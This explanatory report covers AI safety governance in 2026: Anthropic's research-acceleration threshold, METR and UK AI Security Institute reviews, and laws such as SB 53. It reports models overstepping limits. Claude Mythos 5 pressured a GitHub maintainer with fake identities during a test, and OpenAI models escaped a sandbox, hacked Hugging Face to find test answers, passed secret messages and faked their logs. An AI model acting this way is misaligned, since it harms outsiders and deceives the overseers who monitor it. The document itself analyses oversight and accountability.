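On 10 November, Anthropic amended its share filing to tell investors that it had met the scaling policy's threshold for AI-accelerated research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the three versions of the filing. In October the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had happened before. It based the 10 November statement on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than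 on what it had observed in current models.

Under the July version of the policy, there are two ways to meet the threshold. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling of the pace of progress, which Anthropic either observes or expects, that is plausibly due in substantial part to automated research. Doubling the pace means making two normal years of progress in one. If computing power and better methods each normally contribute a threefold gain in a year, or ninefold together, the doubling would require an 81-fold gain in a year.

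Counting expectations makes the rule more cautious, because benchmark results show an acceleration only after the research behind it is finished. But it also makes the claim difficult to check. Zinner notes that the filing doesn't identify the future models or give a date or the amount of acceleration Anthropic expects. Only the day before, the company had reported that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, did not seem to meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. METR, an outside research group, had already estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, outside research group* (Chan and Huamani, 2026).

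Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop or slow down. Anthropic lists what it plans to do at this point:

- Complete ambitious research projects on protecting its models from the best-equipped attackers.
- Log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by people or models.
- Examine Claude's tendencies systematically, including by studying its internal workings.
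- Make its own testers better at breaking its safeguards than the outsiders whom it pays for finding flaws.
- Publish progress in Risk Reports, with review by at least one disinterested outside expert.

Anthropic had already launched the security projects by April. The policy's advice for the whole industry is much stricter. At this threshold, a developer should be able to make a strong case that neither teams backed by leading states nor malicious insiders, up to and including the chief executive, could steal or misuse its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic does not promise to meet that standard unilaterally. It would have to delay only in the two situations that depend on competitors, and OpenAI's rapid progress makes it hard to argue that Anthropic has no close competitor.

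Anthropic's original 2023 policy would have treated a similar finding differently. Its tentative definition of level 4 included models that could greatly speed up AI research, and it required a pause if a model reached a level before that level's precautions were in place. The company might have had the precautions ready, but it would have had to show this before it continued training. In November, by contrast, it told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications".

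Amodei had called in September for the whole industry to slow down. Mowshowitz concludes from the October filing that Anthropic will not slow down alone. In his reading, the company's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals otherwise. If that reading is right, Anthropic is asking investors to fund the same acceleration that its policy treats as a danger.

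## Outside reviewers: scoring public documents and looking inside

Anyone can compare what an AI company publishes with what it promised, but outsiders usually need the company's permission to see its unreleased models or internal reports. In August 2026, the public could read one version of Anthropic's Risk Report, while METR, a non-profit evaluator, read a private version. The two versions gave different impressions of how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

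### Promises to the White House and in Seoul

In July 2023 seven companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised to test their models for dangers and let outsiders test them, to share information about risks, and to protect model weights from theft. They also promised to reward people who report flaws, mark AI-generated content, publish what their models can and cannot do, research risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change. The commitments included no penalty for breaking them and no system for checking whether the companies kept them.

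At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025, and to set thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds. Outsiders could easily check whether a company had published its framework on time, but they would have more trouble showing that it had broken the promise to stop, because each company set its own thresholds and judged its own models.

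### Sixteen companies and thirty indicators

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. They then searched what the 16 signatories had published by the end of 2024 and gave each company a point for every indicator its documents showed it had met. They left out leaks and press reports, so a company could influence its score by choosing what to publish.

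The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 points, and Apple came last with 13%, or four points. Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for developers of advanced AI, took the top six places with at least 60% each.

The 16 companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. Together they earned about eight of the 48 possible points across three indicators, and 11 of them, including Meta and Nvidia, earned none.

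The eleven companies that scored zero may still have protected their models. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, they had not promised to publish evidence of compliance, and describing their defences in detail may help a thief. Some signatories also do little model development, so they had few weights to guard. Wang and colleagues knew that a company might be keeping its promise without disclosing it, but still gave it a zero because the promises were public and the public had no other way to check them.

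The opposite error is harder to spot, because a scorer who reads only company documents cannot detect decoupling and may reward it. The seventh commitment included "empowering trust and safety teams", and the researchers made this one of their indicators. A company could earn the point by describing its team well, even if managers ignored the team whenever it objected to a launch. The medicine chatbot's developer could likewise have earned the point for internal red teaming.

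Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments include a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. They also want companies to report, perhaps after six months, what they did for each promise and whether they would have done it anyway. Without that last detail, even a score of 100% wouldn't show that the promises had changed anything.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind the 2018 pledge on autonomous weapons, grades developers on a wider range of evidence. For the summer 2026 edition of its *AI Safety Index*, reviewers graded nine companies, not including Microsoft, on 37 indicators in six areas. The table gives the results for four companies whose reviewers and commitments are covered in earlier sections.

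| Company | Overall | Governance and accountability | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C− | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C− | F |

Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D−, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company scored above a D+ on "existential safety", which concerns preparations for AI that could threaten humanity's survival.

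Small differences in these grades mean little. OpenAI dropped from a C+ to a C between the winter and summer editions, but its score of 2.28 was 0.02 below the C+ cutoff. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that the scores do not certify how safely any particular model performs in use.

Public documents are much better evidence of what a company has stopped promising. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the index's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. Reviewers needed only the old and new texts to see this, but they would need access to a company's laboratory to find out whether it had been following the commitment.

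### What METR made of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's Risk Reports are a good test of how much more an outsider can learn with access. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argued that catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) was unlikely. The argument combined three claims: that the models were unlikely to be able to do much harm in secret, that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the damage if the company was wrong.

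Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They had read only the internal version of the report, and they called their review "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put much less trust in Anthropic's safeguards and in its training of the models to behave well.

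The distinction matters because if a model is safe because it can't carry out a complicated plan unnoticed, the next model may not be safe. METR considered the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led the reviewers to think its monitoring was weaker than it would appear to someone scoring only the public document.

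Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues report that they changed some wording and a point of method but none of their conclusions. Still, the company could have blocked this critical review, and readers can't tell how many reviews companies have vetoed.

METR had been harsher about an earlier report. In February Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR reviewed that argument with access to extra private material and wrote in *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public report when it published this assessment in May, and it issued an updated review to cover the changes.

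### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR had much closer access for its next project, a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, held about 15 interviews, and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. This took the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks.

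They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This figure is based largely on Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, which METR estimated had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration but was very unsure.

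The same day, METR published a second review of the August Risk Report (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). METR agreed that the July models had posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold, a doubling of the pace of progress.

The private version of the Risk Report made the biggest difference here. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two texts. Anthropic publicly described the speed-up from AI as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while its central estimate in the private version was just under two. It thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

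Anthropic's public sentence matched its best estimate, so it wasn't false. But a reader would naturally have assumed that the company was comfortably below its threshold, when it was so close that it couldn't tell whether it had met it. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, although there is no public evidence that METR's work prompted the announcement.

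### What METR was not allowed to publish

Readers of the acceleration study had to take much of it on trust. The terms of the work let Anthropic redact anything not already public and let METR disclose that Anthropic had done so. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for its conclusions. The redacted material included estimates of progress in training methods, details of what was slowing the research down, and forecasts.

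Anthropic's stated reason was that this information could speed up other developers. That concern is serious, since a detailed account of how to accelerate AI research would help the people a safety evaluator would like to slow down. It is also convenient for Anthropic, because the same secrets are worth a great deal of money. An outsider cannot tell whether a redaction protects the public or the company's lead. METR had been able to share more in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

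Partway through, Anthropic also dropped METR's planned check of how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not yet reached a conclusion. Outsiders would have needed this kind of figure to check OpenAI's promise of 20% to its Superalignment team.

### The UK AI Security Institute

The British government has had its own AI evaluator since November 2023. It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, when it became the UK AI Security Institute. It has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in government funding, so it doesn't rely on AI companies to pay its staff. Companies take part voluntarily, because the institute has no legal power over them. It can't demand a model, block a release or impose a fine, according to *UK AI Safety Institute Has No Enforcement Powers* (2026).

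Companies that take part sometimes give the UK's AI Security Institute access that few others get. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, institute staff test leading systems before and after deployment, and developers use the findings to strengthen their safeguards. The public seldom learns which launches this covers. Google DeepMind had given the institute early access to Gemini 3, and in January 2026 an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the government does not give "a running commentary" on models being tested. Without a list of tested models, outsiders cannot work out how many important models the institute did not test.

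A test of Claude Mythos 5 shows what the institute can find, and that deep access carries its own risks. The institute asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, a standard exercise in computer security. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the usual safeguards against cyberattacks were off and the model had internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. In one run, it used fake identities to press a software maintainer on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, to approve malicious code. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

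The institute published its account in August 2026 and no longer enables internet access by default in these tests. Anthropic published its analysis in October alongside an independent report. Switching off the safeguards revealed behaviour that a test of the public product might have missed, but it also let the test affect the outside world. Evaluators who want this kind of access need strong containment, so companies have a fair reason to be selective about whom they admit.

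### Proposals for independent audits

How much an outsider can conclude depends heavily on their access. Before Mythos 5 was released in June, METR (2026) could send the model tasks and received a small amount of extra information from Anthropic. METR ran 38 of its hardest software tasks and found them too easy to establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. It judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't automate research projects lasting several weeks, but based this partly on background knowledge and what Anthropic had shared.

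Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in September 2026 that every leading developer give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access." The evaluators would check whether the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models. Anthropic began doing this in October. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that six METR staff moved into Anthropic's offices and can publish without a company veto. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that Anthropic can require some sensitive findings to be redacted.

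Companies also jointly pledged in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Wang and colleagues' advice about precise commitments applies here, because "partner with" could mean a year inside the laboratory or a short test of a finished product.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, focus on one kind of evidence, records of how companies use their chips. They want companies to log every use, publish totals by purpose, and let auditors check them. In their example, a developer agrees to slow down and cuts research on new capabilities from 66% of its computing power to 20%. They think extra auditing measures could limit the error to about 6% even if a company tried to cheat. Companies may resist these audits, which are close to the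 check that Anthropic dropped from METR's study.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that auditing is the right model yet. Cotra worked on METR's investigation of the incident in which OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. An auditor needs a definite claim to check, and Cotra thinks companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to prove or disprove. Cotra argues that outside investigators should instead act more like scientists, who form hypotheses, gather evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Readers could then form their own views and notice if an evaluator had been too friendly. Six weeks later, METR's November study fell short of that standard because Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence.

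The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, proposed the strongest powers. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) summarises the institute's July plan for a dedicated regulator that could compel companies to provide models for testing, set conditions for their release, and intervene when it found harm. Unlike METR, the regulator would not need a company's invitation to test its models.

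### Who pays, and who is available

METR took no payment from Anthropic for the acceleration study, but it accepted free use of the company's models, mostly to analyse data. It raises money from donors, and in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) it sought about $5 million for each of its main lines of work. Taxpayers fund the UK institute. Anthropic is also working with Accenture, a consulting company which normally sells its services to clients.

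The biggest developers could easily afford embedded evaluators. If six evaluators each cost $500,000 a year, the total would be $3 million, less than a thousandth of Anthropic's quarterly revenue. If developers paid that sum into a common pool and someone else chose the evaluators, this would resemble the trial in which environmental auditors reported more accurately. The expense would be harder for a small company to bear, particularly if a full audit took months.

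Qualified auditors are scarcer than money. An auditor needs to understand the newest training methods, and most people who do can earn far more by building models. One organisation, METR, has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and also works with the UK institute and the European AI Office. METR disclosed that one member of the acceleration team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. It sensibly had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work, but the problem will recur as long as auditors and laboratories recruit from the same small group.

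In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of the companies' employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also argues that METR has too few people for the job and that Anthropic can take back any authority it grants.

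The objection about authority is the hardest to answer. The social ties are a concern, but METR's published criticisms of Anthropic suggest that it is more than a friendly reviewer. METR has no comparable way to address its dependence on access. It noted in the acceleration study that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect whether companies give it access again. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not depend on the company financially or operationally, yet the METR team uses Anthropic's offices, equipment and internal tools.

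| Question | Scorers of public documents | METR inside Anthropic, since October 2026 | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and dismisses? | Researchers or a non-profit, independently of the companies | METR employs the team, but Anthropic can end its access | The British government, though companies decide whether to take part |
| Who pays? | Universities and non-profits | Donors, with free use of Anthropic's models and offices | Taxpayers |
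| What may they see? | Published documents and companies' answers to surveys | Much of what an employee sees | Some unreleased models, sometimes with safeguards off |
| May they publish? | Yes | Yes, but Anthropic can require redactions | Yes, though the government does not list the models under test |
| Does their "no" hold? | No | No | No |

### Has an outside finding changed a release?

The clearest publicly known case is SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra, which led OpenAI to correct one variant before launch. As far as anyone outside the company knows, this did not change the launch date.

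Other findings have led companies to repair safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI reported in 2025 that they had worked with the UK institute and its American counterpart to test and strengthen their defences, according to Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*. In 2026 METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring AI agents inside the company. Bot Mutiny reports that they found vulnerabilities and that OpenAI said it had patched the ones affecting its live systems, though METR had not verified the patches.

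No finding by METR or the UK institute is publicly known to have delayed or stopped a release. There may be unreported cases, since a company that holds back a model after a bad test has little reason to announce it. Timing also limits these reviews. METR's two verdicts on the August Risk Report appeared three to four months after the July date for which Anthropic had assessed its models, too late to affect that assessment, though they could inform decisions about later models.

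A company has a strong incentive to accept a repair that takes a few days and spares it embarrassment. It has less incentive to accept a delay of months, which may cost it far more than it saves, as in the invented launch. None of these outside reviewers can make the company wait. In August 2026 the British minister defended voluntary testing but declined to rule out legislation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

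## Laws that make companies publish and follow their safety policies

Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. New York has passed a similar law that takes effect in January 2027. The European Union also imposes safety duties, and it lets a regulator test models and take them off the market. None of these laws requires a company to get a regulator's approval before releasing a model.

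### How SB 53 turns a policy into a duty

Twelve companies had published safety frameworks by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). California's Senate Bill 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish them. Mission Local reports that Newsom vetoed a stricter bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener, in 2024. That bill would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down.

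The text of the law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), sets out these rules:

1. A "frontier developer" has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of the duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, whose revenue (including affiliated companies) exceeded $500 million in the previous year.
2. A large developer must write, publish and comply with a framework for catastrophic risks. It must describe its approach to ten subjects, including danger thresholds, safeguards, outside evaluators, protection of model weights and risks from using models internally.
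3. The developer must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons.
4. By the time it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the part that outside evaluators played.
5. It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses.
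6. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether it follows its framework. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt.
7. It must report a "critical safety incident" to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.
8. A violation can cost up to $1 million, and only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty.

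SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must threaten more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. It must also involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. Wrong doses from the medicine chatbot would not qualify, however many patients they harmed. The law therefore does little for reviewers who work on bias, privacy or ordinary product safety.

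Companies also have a lot of freedom over what their policies say. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in its analysis of the bill that developers only have to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. A company may redact trade secrets from its published documents if it describes and justifies the redactions. The law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, which could matter for agreements like the one Google signed with the Pentagon.

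### One broken promise, with and without the law

Suppose a developer with $3 billion in yearly revenue publishes a framework that requires outsiders to test its models that are best at hacking for four weeks before release. A rival announces a launch, and the developer's chief executive releases its new model after two weeks of testing. In its release report, the company states that it completed all the tests its framework required.

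If the framework were a voluntary promise, a critic who discovered the truth could embarrass the company. An authority might try to invoke general laws on deceptive business practices, but it would probably have to show that the claim misled customers. The company could answer that its policy was only a guide and had always been open to change.

The company has violated SB 53 both by failing to follow its framework and by making a false statement about it. The attorney general would have to prove only that the testing stopped after two weeks, not that the model was dangerous or had hurt anyone. A lawsuit could also force the company to hand over test records and emails, which a journalist could not do.

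The penalty itself is small. If a court counted two violations, the company would pay at most $2 million. The early release would have saved it $20 million, using the first section's figure of $10 million for each week of delay. The law doesn't explain how to count violations, so a court might find more than two, but it would need to find more than 20 for the fines to exceed the savings.

The law probably has more effect before the launch. The head of safety can now tell the chief executive that releasing the model early would be illegal, without having to persuade anyone that it would cause harm. Company lawyers have a reason to agree, because they would have to defend the false report.

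However, SB 53 binds a company only to its current framework, and the managers restrained by that framework can rewrite it. The chief executive could change "four weeks" to "adequate testing" the day before the launch. The law appears to allow this, as long as the company publishes the new wording and a justification within 30 days, so the public might learn of the change only after the release.

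### The hack that California did not have to hear about

The Hugging Face attack in July 2026 exposed a gap in the reporting rule. *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a legislative hearing, describes how OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers to look for the test's answers. The models took about 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July. Yet a state emergency official told the hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

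Nobody was hurt, and there is no sign of damage close to $1 billion. But even without an injury, the law can require a report if a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring and this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Mission Local reports that the agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. The law exempts deception during a test "designed to elicit this behavior", but OpenAI was testing whether the models could hack, not whether they would deceive it. OpenAI therefore arguably had to report the faked logs, although state officials concluded otherwise.

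Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, argue that the incident shows the need for better rules on sharing information. Requiring companies to report serious escapes before anyone dies would give the state a chance to act on a warning. The state would have to define such escapes carefully, or companies would overwhelm it with reports of trivial test failures.

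### New York's version

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, is similar to California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul approved it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. When she announced that agreement, she said the law would set a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The amendments define a large developer by its revenue, as California does, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

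New York's law differs most from California's in who can develop the rules. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can write detailed regulations and shares enforcement with the attorney general, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes that earlier drafts of California's law would have let the attorney general revise key definitions, but under the final law the Department of Technology only recommends changes to the legislature.

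In the invented breach, a New York regulator might be able to issue a rule defining adequate testing. The company could then no longer escape its duty by choosing a vaguer word. How much this helps will depend on the rules the regulator writes and whether they survive any court challenge.

### The European duties and the Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses "systemic risk". Providers of such models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. These duties apply regardless of what a company has promised in its own policy.

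The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025, explains how providers can meet these duties. Signing it is voluntary, but companies that do not sign must show in another way that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Groups led by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote the safety and security chapter, which the European Commission says concerns only the small number of companies with the most advanced models.

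The Code's rules on internal responsibility bear directly on the weaknesses of responsible-AI teams. A company that signs must divide four jobs among its leaders and staff:

- A board committee or similar body oversees the risks.
- Executives who run research or products are responsible for the risks their work creates.
- At least one senior executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors how the others manage risk. This person may not also run the research or product work that creates it.
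- Internal auditors or outsiders check whether the system works.

The company must give these people enough staff, money, computing power and information. In the medicine chatbot example, the reviewers and the product team might have answered to the same vice-president. The Code's third rule would prevent that arrangement for the senior risk executive at a company with a systemic-risk model. It does not give that executive a veto, so the chief executive could still go ahead with a launch.

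Signatories must also have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their models, unless the model is about as safe as one the company has already assessed, or the company searched early and found nobody qualified. In the second case, the company must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Qualified evaluators are scarce, so the second exception could become important.

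The company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, but it must send its framework and a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The company can publish a summary instead of the full documents. Because the AI Office receives both, it can compare the full version with the public one, as METR did with Anthropic's Risk Report.

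The AI Office could do little about a bad report until 2 August 2026, when the Commission's enforcement powers took effect. The Commission can now demand documents, evaluate a model and require access to it, order corrective measures, and impose fines, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

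For the invented developer, 3% of turnover would be $90 million. Releasing two weeks early saved it $20 million, so the maximum fine would make the early release unprofitable if the company saw more than about a 22% chance of paying it. But the Commission would have to show that the company had intentionally or negligently broken the AI Act. Breaking its own four-week rule would not be enough by itself.

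| Question | California under SB 53 | The EU's AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and dismisses? | Voters elect the attorney general. The governor is in charge of the emergency office. | The European Commission |
| Who pays? | Taxpayers | Taxpayers |
| What may they see? | Incident reports, summaries of internal risk assessments, and evidence from investigations | Company documents and, if necessary, the model |
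| May they publish? | Anonymised yearly reports from 2027, and court filings | Yes, within confidentiality rules |
| Does their "no" hold? | SB 53 gives them no power to stop a release | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model, subject to the EU's courts |

### The position in December 2026

| Rules | In force | Later dates |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | First yearly state reports due from 1 January 2027 |
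| New York's RAISE Act | Not yet | 1 January 2027 |
| EU duties on general-purpose models | August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 | Models released before August 2025 must comply by 2 August 2027 |
| EU rules on high-risk AI systems | Delayed | 2 December 2027 for independent systems, 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products |

The delay to the high-risk rules matters most for ordinary products, because those rules cover uses such as hiring and credit. Illinois has also enacted a law on advanced AI, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

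The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for a model with a High cybersecurity rating. OpenAI replied that these safeguards were needed only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and that the wording was "ambiguous" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

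After the Hugging Face attack, Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, announced an investigation of OpenAI. In the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), sent in August, a group of state attorneys general blamed the company's "inability or unwillingness to ensure the safety of its products" and threatened "decisive action". It is unclear whether Bonta is relying on SB 53 or broader state laws. No penalty under SB 53 is publicly known.

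The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect. Providers of systemic-risk models had to answer extra questions about their safety duties, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office is not publicly known to have fined a company or withdrawn a model.

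California's lawmakers are already trying to go further than SB 53. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes two bills introduced on 7 December. AB 1, from the head of the Assembly's privacy committee, would build on SB 53. SB 27 would limit how much computing power companies can devote to AI research and set minimum spending on safety. A day later, PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) reported that lawmakers wanted to station independent auditors inside the companies. An earlier draft of SB 53 required yearly outside audits from 2030, according to the committee's analysis of that draft, but the final law does not.

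### Federal attempts to override the states

In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI rules from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI regulation, shortly before Hochul approved the RAISE Act (PYMNTS's *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks*, 2026). The order directed the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court and called for a national framework. It did not cancel SB 53, because a president cannot repeal a state law by executive order.

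Congress could pass a law that overrides state AI laws, and SB 53 yields to any such law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which covers events to June 2026, describes passing one as the government's stated goal. A bipartisan group of legislators has drafted a Great American AI Act that would make leading developers disclose risks, according to the Washington Examiner's *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face*. But the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law in September.

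A single national law would spare companies from following several slightly different state laws. Whether it benefited the public would depend on what it required. If it imposed weaker duties than the state laws and stopped states from adding their own, employees and attorneys general would have less to enforce.

### Employees who report a danger

All these laws depend on people inside the companies, because outsiders would rarely notice that a test had ended two weeks early. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The signatories included Daniel Kokotajlo, who revealed Microsoft's unapproved tests in India. A few weeks earlier, journalists had revealed that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, or risk losing shares they had already earned.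 OpenAI said it would release former staff from those terms.

The letter argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, but that many of the dangers of AI did not involve breaking the law. It asked companies to accept four principles, and the law now covers some of what it asked for.

| What the letter asked for | SB 53 | EU whistleblower rules |
|---|---|---|
| No agreements that forbid criticism over risks | Bans contracts that block protected reports, but not all promises to avoid public criticism | A contract cannot remove the right to make a protected report |
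| Anonymous ways to reach the board, regulators and independent experts | An anonymous internal channel at large developers, with quarterly reports to directors, and a state hotline | Internal channels and a confidential tool at the AI Office |
| Freedom to raise concerns in public | Not protected | Protected only in limited cases |
| No retaliation for going public after other channels fail | Not protected | Protected for breaches of EU law if nobody acts in time |

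SB 53 gives special protection to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague who can investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53 or is creating a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk. The protection covers reports of such a danger even if the company has broken no law, which addresses one of the letter's main complaints.

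If the company fires such an employee, the employee must first show that the report probably contributed to the dismissal. The company must then produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. A judge can order a temporary remedy while the case continues, and the company may have to pay the employee's legal fees. Dave, the ethics worker who told Ali and colleagues that he saw "no protections in place", would be better off under these rules only if his job concerned catastrophic risks.

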